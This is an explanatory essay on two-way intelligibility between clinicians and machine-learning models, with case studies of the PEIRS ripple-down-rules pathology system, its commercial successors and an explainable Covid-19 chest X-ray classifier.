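# Machine learning in clinical medicine: where clinicians and models understood each other, and where they did not

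## What counts as an intelligible exchange between a clinician and a model

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of writing out every rule by hand. Hospitals and researchers use it to read X-rays and eye scans, to warn that a patient may have sepsis (organ failure caused by an infection), and to suggest diagnoses and doses. The resulting software is called a model, and it takes in facts about a patient and returns an output. The examples are its training data. Each usually has a label, which is the answer given by a person or a later test, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs on the examples score well by some chosen measure. The model's output for a new patient is called a prediction, even when it concerns the present, such as a diagnosis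 from this morning's X-ray.

An explanation is whatever reasons come with a prediction, such as a chain of rules, a list of findings on the scan, a coloured overlay on the image or a paragraph of prose. If a model works through steps that a person can read, those steps can serve as the explanation. A deep neural network, which passes an image through many layers of arithmetic, has no readable steps, so developers often add a second method that produces an explanation afterwards. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, point out that these added explanations are approximations, because the model that explains is usually not the model that predicted.

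Information can pass between clinician and model in two directions. The model can give the clinician a prediction with its reasons, and the clinician can check, accept or dispute that prediction. The clinician can also give the model information that it can use. Baskar and colleagues observe that most research on explainable AI assumes only the first direction.

A message is intelligible if its recipient understands it, and the evidence of understanding is what the recipient does next. Intelligibility therefore depends on the sender, the message and the recipient. A printout that answers a kidney specialist's question may be useless to a surgeon. A clinician's message is intelligible to a model if the model can use it, which does not imply that the model has a mind.

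### What a clinician can tell a model

Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, describe a generic decision-support system and identify where a specialist's knowledge can enter it: the data, the measure of success (which they call a "utility function"), the model's structure and parameters, and any questions and answers exchanged. They concede that someone who doesn't know how the system works internally is unlikely to change the model's structure or parameters, which leaves most clinicians with the data, the measure of success, and the questions and answers.

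Labels are the most familiar contribution clinicians make to a model. ARDA, a tool that examines eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), was trained on labels from more than 100 clinicians. Clinicians can label data without knowing how a model works, which is why labelling can be done on a large scale. But a label conveys little, because it gives the clinician's answer without the reasons for it.

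A clinician can convey more by sharing medical knowledge, telling the developers which findings matter, how they relate to one another and what to call them. The model can then work in those terms. But if two patients with different diseases look identical in those terms, no correction that a specialist later writes in them can tell the two apart, as Srinivasan and colleagues note.

The goal has to be specified separately from the facts. A model trained for plain accuracy treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms a ward will tolerate for each case caught, and that is a clinical judgement even when an engineer makes it by default.

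Corrections come after the model has produced an output that the clinician thinks is wrong. A lasting correction changes how the model treats later patients. PEIRS, a laboratory system of the early 1990s that pathologists maintained themselves, worked this way. A single-case correction changes only the output for the present patient. The clinician overrides a finding that the model has misread and the prediction shifts, but the model makes the same mistake on the next patient with the same feature. Both are useful, but only lasting corrections accumulate. Srinivasan and colleagues suspect that nothing exhausts a specialist's patience faster than a machine that repeats its errors on the same kind of data, and they note that a model built once and then frozen will do this.

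### From scrutable to refutable

Concern about intelligibility is older than today's neural networks. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a chess program for a single endgame, king and queen against king and rook. He had computed the right move for every possible position and stored the moves in a table. International masters, playing the stronger side, could not beat it. They found its defence bizarre and asked for the strategy behind it, but there was none beyond looking up the move in the table. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, told the story as a warning, which Srinivasan and colleagues retell. If a similar program ran air traffic control or a power station, a supervisor who saw a strange decision could not tell whether it was a malfunction or a brilliant choice. Michie concluded that a responsible design must make decisions "not only scrutable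 but refutable".

Michie also published a classification of machine-learning systems in 1988, which the later work takes as its starting point. A weak system only has to get better at predicting as it receives more data. A strong system must also express what it has learned in a form that people can comprehend, which Michie took to mean symbols, such as logical rules. A very accurate model that cannot explain itself is therefore still weak in Michie's sense. For a system to be ultra-strong, according to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), the user must come to understand what the system has learned and then perform better than someone who studied only the training data.

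Baskar and colleagues find two gaps in Michie's classification. It covers only communication from machine to human, and it proposes no way to assess whether the human has understood. Michie wrote of a "human window", the range of explanations that a human brain has the memory and speed to follow. By symmetry, there ought to be a machine window too, a range of human messages that a given program can use, but his classification does not include one.

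The 2022 paper is mainly about that missing half. In it, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that designers of decision-support tools should aim for repeated exchanges in which each side can use what the other sends, rather than one-off explanations. A model with unlimited data and computing power might rediscover everything a specialist already knows, but real projects have limited amounts of both. It would be perverse for a specialist who knows about these limits to withhold helpful knowledge, and even one who doesn't know about them would be sensible to supply it, since the model can ignore whatever turns out to be redundant. The paper also considers what happens after an explanation fails, comparing the usual explainable system to a car whose speedometer reads in furlongs per fortnight and whose brakes do nothing. A doctor who spots an error in an explanation but has no way to report it to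 the system is in roughly that position.

Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown because randomised trials support them, and some experts think medicine should treat models the same way, testing them rigorously without requiring explanations. The paper accepts that this can be enough. Its example is ARDA, a tool that has been through a clinical trial and is meant for clinics where one clinician may see thousands of patients a day. The paper limits its claim to settings where someone needs an explanation. That seems a reasonable standard, but it covers only what models convey to clinicians. Even a model that explains nothing to clinicians has usually depended on them for its labels.

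### Six sufficient conditions

To make the position checkable, the authors wrote down conditions, which they call axioms, under which an observer may conclude that a message was intelligible. The 2022 paper began with two axioms and ended with four. An early version of the follow-up, *A Protocol for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Learn and Explain* (2023), extended the set to six. The later version by Baskar and colleagues, published in the 2025 volume of the journal *Machine Learning*, keeps all six.

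Three of them concern what the human supplies. A human's explanation is intelligible to the machine if

- the machine ratifies it (confirmation),
- the machine refutes it (refutation), or
- the machine performs better because of it (performance).

The other three are the same with the roles reversed. A machine's explanation is intelligible to the human if the human ratifies it, refutes it or performs better because of it. Refutation is a sign of understanding because a person normally has to follow an argument to say what is wrong with it.

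Each of these axioms gives a sufficient condition for intelligibility, not a necessary one, so an observer may infer intelligibility when a condition holds but can conclude nothing when it doesn't. A clinician who understands an explanation perfectly and moves on to the next patient without a word has satisfied no axiom, even though the explanation was intelligible. Silence doesn't show whether the clinician understood, which matters in hospitals because most computer output there gets no recorded reply.

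An example from Srinivasan and colleagues illustrates the performance axiom. Scattered points are marked plus or minus, with no visible pattern, and a program that tries to predict the mark of a new point does no better than guessing. A geographer then supplies a world map to go underneath, which shows that the plus points are all port cities. The program's accuracy rises to 100 per cent, so by the axiom the map was intelligible to it. If the program had already contained an equivalent map, the geographer's message would not have improved its accuracy, and the axiom would not have settled whether the message was intelligible, even though the program could use it.

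The same authors report actual results from drug design, where researchers gave two kinds of neural network the definitions of about 100 chemical relations, such as ring structures and functional groups. They compared each network's performance with and without the definitions on 73 datasets. The simpler network, a multi-layer perceptron, improved on 71 and got worse on 2. The other, a graph neural network, improved on 63, stayed level on 9 and got worse on 1. Under the axiom, the chemists' knowledge was intelligible to a network on the datasets where its performance improved. An older toxicology study shows more clearly that intelligibility depends on the recipient. Two symbolic learning programs received the same knowledge in the same notation, in growing batches, and the second batch raised one program's accuracy but lowered the other's.

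### The protocol, step by step

Axioms specify when to infer intelligibility but not how to conduct a conversation. Baskar and colleagues add a set of rules for exchanging messages, which they call PXP (for "predict and explain"). The rules treat both parties identically. Each must be able to make a prediction, explain it, learn from new information, and judge whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Each session concerns one case, here one patient.

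Suppose the model begins a session about a chest X-ray with the prediction "pneumonia" and the explanation "opacity in the right lower lobe". The clinician compares the prediction with her own, then the explanation with her own. Each may match or not, so there are four possibilities.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | ratify | revise or refute |
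| **Predictions differ** | revise or refute | reject |

If the clinician also diagnosed pneumonia because of the same opacity, she ratifies. If she sees neither pneumonia nor any opacity, she rejects. If she agrees with only the diagnosis or only the explanation, she reconsiders after reading the model's message. For example, she may have seen the same opacity but attributed it to a collapsed section of lung. If she now agrees with the model on both diagnosis and explanation, she revises, and if she still disagrees, she refutes. Her reply always includes her current prediction and explanation as well as the tag, so the model can compare them with its own. The two then swap roles and repeat the procedure until one side ends the session.

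The parties must be compatible, meaning that within the session they make the same judgment about whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Two parties could still refute each other forever, so the number of times a reply can repeat is capped. With this cap, every session between compatible parties provably ends.

An observer can now judge intelligibility from the tags. A session is one-way intelligible for a party if that party sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" tag and no "reject" tags. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both parties. Whether the model's messages were intelligible to the clinician therefore depends on the tags in the clinician's replies.

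The definition is stricter than the axioms in one respect. A single refutation is enough under the axioms to show that the human understood, but under the definition a clinician who only ever refutes has not shown it. Baskar and colleagues made this change deliberately. The choice of rule greatly changes the results for a radiologist's ratings of 30 explanations from a Covid-19 classifier.

### Hypothetical machines

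The paper applies the definitions to a few invented machines. In the sequences below, M stands for the machine, C for the clinician, and "init" for the opening message.

| Machine | Tags in order | Intelligible for the clinician | Intelligible for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | M init, C refute, M revise, C ratify, C end | yes | yes |
| Helpful | M init, C revise, M ratify, C end | yes | yes |
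| Obdurate | M init, C refute, M refute, C refute (and so on), C end | no | no |
| Lucky, one round | M init, C refute, C end | no | no |
| Lucky, many rounds | M init, C refute, M revise, C refute, M revise (and so on), C end | no | yes |
| Incomprehensible | M init, C reject, C end | no | no |

The sessions with the compliant machine and the helpful machine are both two-way intelligible. In the first, the clinician objects, the machine changes its model to fit the objection, and the clinician approves the result. In the second, the clinician learns from the machine and changes her mind.

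The obdurate machine cannot or does not change. It responds to each refutation with another, neither side ever ratifies or revises, and the session fails for both. It corresponds to a model that developers froze before delivery, although most frozen models don't send refutations at all.

A machine can get the diagnosis right by chance and explain it with gibberish. Scoring predictions alone would give it full marks, but under the protocol the clinician refutes the explanation. If the machine keeps changing its model and keeps producing nonsense, Baskar and colleagues class the session as intelligible for the machine alone. This is hard to square with the paper's appendix, which allows a "revise" only when the new prediction and the new explanation both agree with the message just received. A machine whose explanation is still nonsense could not meet that condition. The classification works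 only if any change counts as a revision. Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) programmed this looser rule when they ran the protocol with a language model in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*. How much a "revise" shows therefore depends on which rule was used.

Last comes the incomprehensible machine, whose prediction and explanation both mean nothing to the clinician. She rejects, and the session is over.

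### Where tags and understanding come apart

Tags record behaviour, and each of the four can mislead about what lies behind it.

The paper's definition does not count refutation on its own as evidence of intelligibility, because a recipient can refute a message without understanding it. In the paper's example, someone receives a mathematical proof, refutes it and leaves. He may have found a bad step, or he may not have been able to follow the proof at all, and the tag is the same either way. But the definition also excludes the expert who understood everything, disagreed for good reasons and had no time for a second round.

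The "reject" tag has a similar defect. A clinician uses it when the model is incomprehensible, but also when the model is perfectly clear and she considers both its diagnosis and its reasoning wrong. Under the original rules, a party that disagrees on both counts doesn't try to learn from the message, so no tag could record that a model had shown a doctor something wholly new and persuaded her. Mestha and colleagues also relaxed this rule by preventing either party from rejecting until the exchange has run for a minimum number of messages.

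In medicine, the more worrying tags are the ones that signal agreement, ratify and revise. A clinician may ratify because she has checked the reasoning, or because she is tired and the machine is usually right. She may revise because the explanation taught her something or because she deferred to it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, is well documented, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite evidence that specialists sometimes fail to override machine errors. Their proof that the definition agrees with the axioms assumes that whoever revises improves by doing so. When that assumption holds, a clinician's revision is a sign of learning, but when it fails, the definition can count abandoning a correct diagnosis as successful communication. The paper suggests calling a system ultra-strong if every session is intelligible for the human and the human revises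 at least once, but Michie's standard also requires the human to get better at the task.

A clinician and a model can agree on a wrong diagnosis, and their session will still be two-way intelligible. Consensus guarantees a correct diagnosis only if one of them has the answer from the protocol's "oracle", a source whose answers are always correct. In a hospital, the oracle might stand for a biopsy or the eventual outcome.

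A more basic weakness is that every tag depends on a judgement about whether two explanations agree. Agreement between logical rules can be calculated, but Baskar and colleagues expect that judging ordinary medical prose may require another model trained on data. The measurement of understanding would then be only as good as that model.

Following Michie, researchers have defined the comprehensibility of a set of rules as people's average accuracy in classifying new cases after they study the rules briefly and put them away, as *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) explains. Asking people whether they understood takes less work but is less reliable, because how well they know the subject can bias the answer, as *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) cautions. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton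 and colleagues, 2020) measured the performance of people learning simple two-person games. Those given machine-learned rules did significantly better than people who taught themselves when the rules fitted within human cognitive limits, and significantly worse when the rules exceeded those limits. The rules were symbolic in both conditions, so they would have met Michie's requirement for a strong system. To find out whether its model's explanations help or harm doctors' performance, a clinic would have to compare doctors who see them with doctors who don't.

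## PEIRS: a laboratory system that pathologists corrected case by case

Doctors who order hormone blood tests may not know how to interpret the numbers the laboratory sends back, so chemical pathologists, the specialists who oversee such laboratories, add a line or two of interpretation to some reports. In the 1980s, researchers at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, part of the St Vincent's Hospital campus in Sydney, wrote GARVAN-ES1, a program to do this for thyroid tests. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules supplied by a human specialist, and it went into routine use in 1984. According to Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, it produced some 6,000 interpretations a year, using about 650 rules that covered 60 diagnoses.

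Conventional expert systems were hard to maintain because any rule could interact with any other. Someone who changed a rule to fix one patient's report could alter the conclusions for other patients without noticing, and the risk grew with every new rule. The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1 managed to add about two rules a day.

According to Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, experts explained why a judgement was correct but never how they had reached it, and their reasons changed with the context. A pathologist explaining why a patient has disease X and not disease Y will mention whatever separates the two. If the alternative is disease Z, she will mention something else. Programmers usually interviewed the expert and wrote the answers down as general rules, which left out the question that had prompted each answer.

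A pathologist's reasons for a conclusion, like the explanations that developers add to neural networks, may not describe how the conclusion came about. Paul Compton, one of the developers of GARVAN-ES1, and his colleague R. Jansen designed ripple-down rules, a way of storing rules that keeps each justification attached to the case that prompted it. They did this instead of trying to get better explanations from experts.

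### How ripple-down rules work

The rules form a tree. Each rule has conditions and a conclusion, and may have exceptions, which are rules of the same form. The top rule is a default, such as "no comment", that applies to every patient. The program tests the default's exceptions in order until it finds one whose conditions hold, then tests that rule's exceptions in the same way, and continues until no exception applies. Each report's conclusion comes from a single rule, the last one whose conditions held.

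Next to each rule, the program keeps the case that led the pathologist to write it, known as the cornerstone case. A correction then goes like this:

1. The pathologist reads the report, rejects the comment and chooses or writes the right one.
2. The program identifies the rule behind the wrong comment and retrieves its cornerstone case.
3. It lists the features in which the new case differs from the cornerstone case.
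4. The pathologist picks one or more features from the list that justify the new comment.
5. The program makes those features the conditions of a new rule, attaches it as an exception to the faulty rule (after any exceptions already there) and stores the new case with it.

The pathologist never has to decide where the new rule goes, the step that needs a programmer in a conventional system. The new rule can affect only cases that would otherwise have ended at the faulty rule. Gaines and Compton explain that the method adds a rule instead of editing the faulty one because an edit can also send cases back to the rule above. The pathologist would then have to think about both groups of patients.

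When the developers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, they replaced the original 650 rules with about 550 simpler ones, and they wrote ten rules an hour instead of two a day. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage a little, because the diagnoses had already been chosen for the old system, but the difference is still very large.

The requirement that new conditions exclude the stored case protects only the earlier patients whose cases the program stored, the cornerstone cases. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that this is not total validation. If a patient's comment was right the first time, nobody wrote a rule for her and the program didn't store her case. A careless exception could then give the wrong comment to the next patient like her.

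### A thyroid example with invented values

The thyroid gland makes the hormone thyroxine (T4). The pituitary gland releases thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) to make the thyroid produce more T4, so a high TSH with a low T4 usually means the thyroid is underactive. The patients, results and comments below are invented, and the examples assume a normal range of 0.4 to 4.0 for TSH and 10 to 20 for T4.

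| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | male | female |
| Takes thyroxine tablets | no | yes | yes |
| Previous TSH | none | 15 | 70 |
| TSH now | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| T4 now | 6 | 8 | 9 |

When patient A's report arrives, the program contains only the default, so it makes no comment. The pathologist wants the report to read "Suggests an underactive thyroid". There is no cornerstone case to compare with yet, so she can choose any of A's features as the conditions of rule 1. She picks the high TSH and the low T4.

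Patient B also has a high TSH and a low T4, so rule 1 gives him the same comment. The comment is correct but useless, since he already takes thyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The pathologist rejects it and enters "Thyroxine dose may be too low". The program lists how B differs from A: he is male, he takes thyroxine and he has an earlier TSH result. The pathologist picks taking thyroxine as the condition for rule 2, an exception to rule 1.

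Patient C started her tablets six weeks ago. Her results satisfy rule 1 and then rule 2, so the program suggests that her dose may be too low. The pathologist disagrees, because C's TSH has dropped from 70 to 22 and is probably still on its way down. She enters "Responding to treatment, repeat in six weeks". C differs from B in her sex and in her falling TSH, and the pathologist picks the falling TSH. The tree now looks like this:

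- Default: no comment
  - Rule 1: if TSH is high and T4 is low, "Suggests an underactive thyroid"
    - Rule 2: if the patient takes thyroxine, "Thyroxine dose may be too low"
      - Rule 3: if TSH is falling, "Responding to treatment, repeat in six weeks"

Rule 3 would make no sense on its own, because TSH can fall for many reasons and most people with a falling TSH are not recovering from anything. It makes sense only for patients who have already satisfied rules 1 and 2, and the program applies it only to them. The pathologist gave a short reason that depended on this context, and the tree recorded the context for her.

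If she had picked "male" for patient B, the program would have accepted it, because being male does distinguish B from A. Every man with an untreated underactive thyroid would then have received a comment about his tablet dose, even though he was not taking tablets. The program checks only that a condition separates the two cases, so the pathologist has to judge whether it is medically relevant.

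The pathologist also decides how general the rule should be. In a real example that Gaines and Compton published from the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1, the expert could choose among three relevant differences between the new case and the stored one. He could have required all three, but he used only one, that the patient was recorded as sick. This made the rule cover more future patients, with a greater risk of covering the wrong ones.

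### PEIRS at St Vincent's Hospital

The Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System (PEIRS) brought the method into daily use in the hospital's chemical pathology department, where it ran from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book for prospective users of the method, the laboratory's computer before PEIRS could attach only generic comments, triggered by simple conditions such as a result outside the normal range. For anything more specific, a pathologist had to write a comment or select one from a bank.

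PEIRS covered thyroid tests, arterial blood gases (oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity in blood from an artery) and several other groups of tests. A report could include any of about 200 measured substances, though it rarely had more than 20 results. It also showed the patient's last five sets of results. Rules could refer to the current, highest, lowest or average value, or to the net change. A pathologist checked the program's comments.

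The developers wrote about 200 rules before the system went live, and nine months later it had more than 950. Baskar and colleagues give the period as about 120 working days, which is closer to six months, so one of the two figures may count only days when someone worked on the rules. Either way, the total grew by several rules per working day, and it reached about 2,000 by the end. A registrar (a doctor training in the specialty) built the rules as part of the laboratory's ordinary work, without programming skills or a programmer's help.

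Baskar and colleagues report that PEIRS was "right for the right reasons" about 92 per cent of the time, meaning that both the comment and the rules behind it were correct. This test is stricter than accuracy alone, but it depends on someone's judgement of which reasons were right.

They add that the system interpreted about 500 reports a day. *Industrial Applications* states that the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments. Both can be true if the program processed every report but usually added no comment. The number of comments matters for the pathologist's workload. At an error rate of 8 per cent, 100 comments a day would include about eight faulty ones, which one person could plausibly correct, while 500 would include 40.

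PEIRS's main technical limitation was that it could reach only one conclusion per report. A patient with an abnormal thyroid result and an unrelated blood-gas problem needed two comments, so the pathologist had to enter much the same rule in more than one place. The later version, multiple classification ripple-down rules, follows every branch whose conditions hold and can return several comments. A new rule may then affect many more stored cases, so the program shows the expert conflicting cornerstone cases one at a time, and the expert adds conditions until none of them would wrongly receive the new comment. Compton and colleagues found that two or three comparisons were usually enough.

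PEIRS stopped because the hospital's new information system could not send it cases or receive its interpretations, not because pathologists lost interest or the rules became unmanageable.

### The commercial successors

Members of the PEIRS group and some associates founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method, mostly to laboratories. Beamtree Holdings later acquired the company. Customers' pathologists get a few days of training, sometimes start from a small set of rules written by company staff, and then add their own. *Industrial Applications* reports the company's figures of more than 90 sites, over 800 sets of rules and over 28 million patient reports a year. The largest set had about 16,000 rules, which users had added over several years.

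By 2013, one rule set contained about 3,000 rules and had interpreted biochemistry reports for about 7 million patients over some nine years, according to Baskar and colleagues. It stayed in use until October 2022, when it was handling about 8,000 reports a day. What appears to be the same set took 28 hours of rule-writing in its first year and ten hours or less in later years. The median time to add a rule was a minute or two. A pathologist who decides to add a rule has already spotted the feature that makes the comment wrong, so she only has to select it.

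*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) drew on the company's logs of user activity. Experts went on adding rules for years, and neither the size nor the age of the rule set slowed them down. This is good evidence that the method solved the problem that had defeated GARVAN-ES1, but weaker evidence that other specialists would adopt it, a question the paper leaves open. *Industrial Applications* reports that all but one of the industrial uses its authors knew of had a champion with previous experience of ripple-down rules. The method seems to have spread through people who had already worked with it rather than through its reputation.

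The software was still in hospital laboratories in 2026. *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening* describes a system that detects chronic kidney disease at Hospital La Fe in Valencia, Spain. It runs on a product from Abbott, a diagnostics company, that uses the RippleDown engine from Pacific Knowledge Systems. The program retrieves a patient's entire laboratory history, diagnoses and treatments, whereas PEIRS had five sets of results. The hospital's study team designed all the kidney-disease logic, including predefined algorithms for judging whether the disease had progressed. Clinicians were still supplying the knowledge, but designing rules in advance differs from correcting a program one report at a time, and the study does not show that the daily exchange between pathologists and program in the PEIRS years continues in Valencia.

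Another reason to be careful about treating the successors as PEIRS on a larger scale is that more than 80 per cent of patient-specific reports across the company's customers go out without a pathologist checking them. Laboratories can set how much checking each kind of comment receives, and it would be odd to have an expert approve the same correct sentence thousands of times. But laboratory staff can't correct a comment that none of them has read, so most reports involve no exchange between pathologist and program.

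Such programs also give no warning when a case lies outside what their rules cover. Compton and colleagues tested a remedy in which the program recorded the values it encountered on each path through the rules and issued a warning if a new patient had a value outside them. In a trial in which researchers rebuilt 600 rules by hand, the warnings caught every error, but about 40 per cent of cases triggered unnecessary warnings. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all. One weakness is that the method checks each value separately, so it can miss a very unusual combination of familiar values.

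### Who supplied the evidence

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who built or sold the systems. Compton helped develop GARVAN-ES1, ripple-down rules and PEIRS, and *Industrial Applications* discloses that he had a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems. He and Lindsay Peters, of the company, helped write the 2011 study of its logs. They also supplied Baskar and colleagues with the data on the rule set that ran until 2022. Ashwin Srinivasan implemented the original PEIRS as a postdoctoral researcher and three decades later co-wrote the intelligibility framework that presents PEIRS as its most direct long-running example from practice.

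The basic facts are probably reliable. Rule counts and dates come from records, and a laboratory is unlikely to run a program on thousands of reports a day for years if its comments are poor. The 92 per cent figure deserves more caution because it rests on a judgement about explanations. The description of PEIRS as extremely successful and the claim that its exchanges with pathologists were two-way also deserve more caution.

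### Was the exchange really two-way?

Baskar and colleagues use the protocol's tags to classify an accepted comment as intelligible for the pathologist only. A correction produces the sequence refute, revise, ratify, which counts as two-way intelligible. Two-way exchanges therefore become rarer as the program improves, and a perfect PEIRS would have had none.

Communication from clinician to model was about as open as it could be. The pathologist corrected the program in her own terms during her ordinary work, and she did not need to understand how it organised its rules. The program checked each correction against a stored case before accepting it, and the correction lasted.

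But the program had to revise whenever the pathologist corrected it. The new rule linked conditions she had selected to a comment she had supplied, so when she then ratified the result, she was approving her own words. A model that worked out for itself what her objection implied would be much more impressive, but the tags would be the same.

The 2,000 rules also don't prove that the pathologist understood the program's explanations. Srinivasan and colleagues write that PEIRS relied entirely on her ability to read, understand and refute the explanation, but to correct a comment she only had to recognise that it was wrong and pick a feature from a list. She could do both without looking at the chain of rules that had produced the comment. She probably did understand the explanations, because the developers found that the expert using PEIRS tended to look up why a mistake had happened, although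 adding a rule didn't require it. The comparison with the cornerstone case was arguably more useful to her than the explanation, since it showed which earlier patient the program had treated as similar and where the two differed.

Srinivasan and colleagues accept a more serious limitation, which is that PEIRS couldn't form a hypothesis of its own and so could never propose an interpretation that its pathologist hadn't already put there. In principle, therefore, it couldn't make her a better pathologist. It could still usefully remind her of what she knew, by helping her perform consistently when she was tired and by drawing her attention to something in a mass of data. Some patients had more than 50 separate series of measurements, with gaps, covering from a few hours to several days.

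The comments went to the doctor who had ordered the test, who might well have learned something from them. *Industrial Applications* cites a 2016 study in which comments recommending referral to a specialist increased the detection of familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of very high cholesterol. By the performance axiom, those comments were intelligible to the doctors who acted on them. The program passed on a pathologist's knowledge to these doctors, but unlike the pathologists, they had no way to correct the program themselves.

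The expert's authority also had a drawback, because the method assumes that whoever rejects a comment is right to do so. If the expert is wrong, the program applies the mistake to every later patient who fits the rule. It also stores the case with the wrong comment attached, and later rules have to leave that comment in place unless someone notices the mistake and corrects the stored case too.

PEIRS's developers decided at the start which measurements and functions the rules could use, and this restricted even a pathologist who was right. Suppose that a fourth invented patient has the same results as patient B and also takes thyroxine, but has forgotten her tablets for the past two weeks. The right comment would be to take them regularly and repeat the test, not to raise the dose. If the record has no field for missed tablets, the list of differences contains nothing useful, and the pathologist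 can see that the comment is wrong but cannot enter the reason.

Accounts differ on how rigid this was. Gaines and Compton regard the chance to introduce new attributes as an advantage of having an expert write the rules. They suggest that an expert who finds two cases that look identical could also gather more data, or accept the uncertainty and list alternative diagnoses. Srinivasan and colleagues describe PEIRS as more restricted, because users could construct new features only by combining the original ones. The two accounts are compatible if the first is about the method and the second about the installed program. Kang and colleagues mention that PEIRS needed a programmer only for the initial modelling of the data, which is also when the vocabulary was set. After that, a pathologist could define a new ratio of two hormones by herself, but she couldn't add data that the hospital's computers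 didn't record.

### Whether PEIRS was machine learning

PEIRS was not machine learning in the usual sense, because the pathologist, rather than the program, found the patterns in the examples. The program organized and stored them. Like a machine-learning system, however, PEIRS improved with experience, case by case. Its readable rules would meet Michie's requirement for a strong system, but only because a person had written them.

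A program can build the same kind of tree without an expert, and comparing the two shows what PEIRS left to its pathologist. Gaines and Compton describe an algorithm called Induct that chooses the conditions by a statistical test. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all cases has a certain diagnosis. A proposed rule selects *s* cases, and *c* of them have the diagnosis. Induct calculates the probability *r* that *s* cases picked at random would include at least *c* correct ones:

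*r* = Σ (from *i* = *c* to *s*) C(*s*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*s* − *i*)

Here C(*s*, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* cases out of *s*. In an invented example, one case in ten has the diagnosis and a rule selects five cases. If all five are correct, *r* is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If only four are correct, *r* is 46 in 100,000. Induct keeps adding the condition that makes *r* smallest until no further condition lowers it. It then repeats the procedure on the remaining cases to create exceptions. The formula doesn't refer to medicine, so Induct would have chosen "male" for patient B if that condition had given the smallest *r*.

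Kang and colleagues compared trees that Induct had learned with trees built by correcting one error at a time, using thyroid cases from GARVAN-ES1 and two sets of board-game positions. They set aside a quarter of the cases to test both. The error rates were similar, though Induct's was slightly lower once it had many cases. A simulated expert, rather than a human, made the corrections using rules that Induct had derived from the complete data, including the quarter set aside for testing. That gave the simulated expert an unfair advantage, although Kang and colleagues also expected it to be a poorer expert than a real one.

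*Industrial Applications* summarises an IBM project that compared human-written ripple-down rules with two machine-learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. They did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address was supposed to look like. Gaines and Compton had already proposed that experts write the rules while cases were scarce and nobody was sure which attributes mattered, and that automatic induction take over once the attributes were settled and a large database was available.

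## A Covid-19 X-ray classifier that explained itself but could not be corrected

PEIRS gave readable reasons because a pathologist had written them all. In *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays* (2020), Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues tried to get readable reasons from a system that had learned from images. The system was meant for places where a chest X-ray is easier and cheaper to obtain than a CT scan. Ashwin Srinivasan, who had implemented PEIRS, co-wrote the paper, and he and later collaborators used the classifier as an example in both of their papers on intelligibility.

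### From X-ray to verdict

The system works in two stages. In the first, neural networks estimate named findings from the image, the signs a radiologist would look for. One network covers conditions such as emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lungs), oedema (fluid in the lungs) and infiltration (a loose term for abnormal shadowing). Another covers whitish areas called opacities. These include ground-glass opacity, a faint haze through which blood vessels still show, and air-space opacification, which is usually denser because fluid or cells have filled the spaces that normally hold air.

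In the second stage, a decision tree uses the findings to classify the image as Covid-19 or not Covid-19. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. An algorithm built this tree from examples. The textual explanation describes the image's path through the tree. The developers restricted the findings to ones that a radiologist had identified, so the explanations use terms that radiologists already know.

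The paper's appendix prints the rules, which amount to the following tree. The numbers are estimated probabilities.

- Air-space opacification above 0.5: Covid-19
- Otherwise, opacity label "missing" above 0.5: not Covid-19
- Otherwise, if infiltration is above 0.406:
  - emphysema 0.122 or less: Covid-19
  - emphysema above 0.122: not Covid-19
- Otherwise, if infiltration is 0.406 or less:
  - emphysema 0.127 or less: not Covid-19
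  - emphysema above 0.127, oedema above 0.085: Covid-19
  - emphysema above 0.127, oedema 0.085 or less: not Covid-19

(The appendix has "0.5 or less" in the "missing" rule. This must be a misprint, because it would contradict the rules for Covid-19 further down.)

The rules are easy to follow, but it is harder to say why they should be right. Emphysema counts against Covid-19 when infiltration is high and is required for Covid-19 when infiltration is low, for no obvious medical reason. Ground-glass opacity was the most common finding in the labelled Covid-19 images, present in 145 of 245, but no rule tests for it directly. The thresholds are also far from what people would ordinarily call "high". If "high" in the explanations means any value above a threshold, an emphysema probability of 13 per cent would be high.

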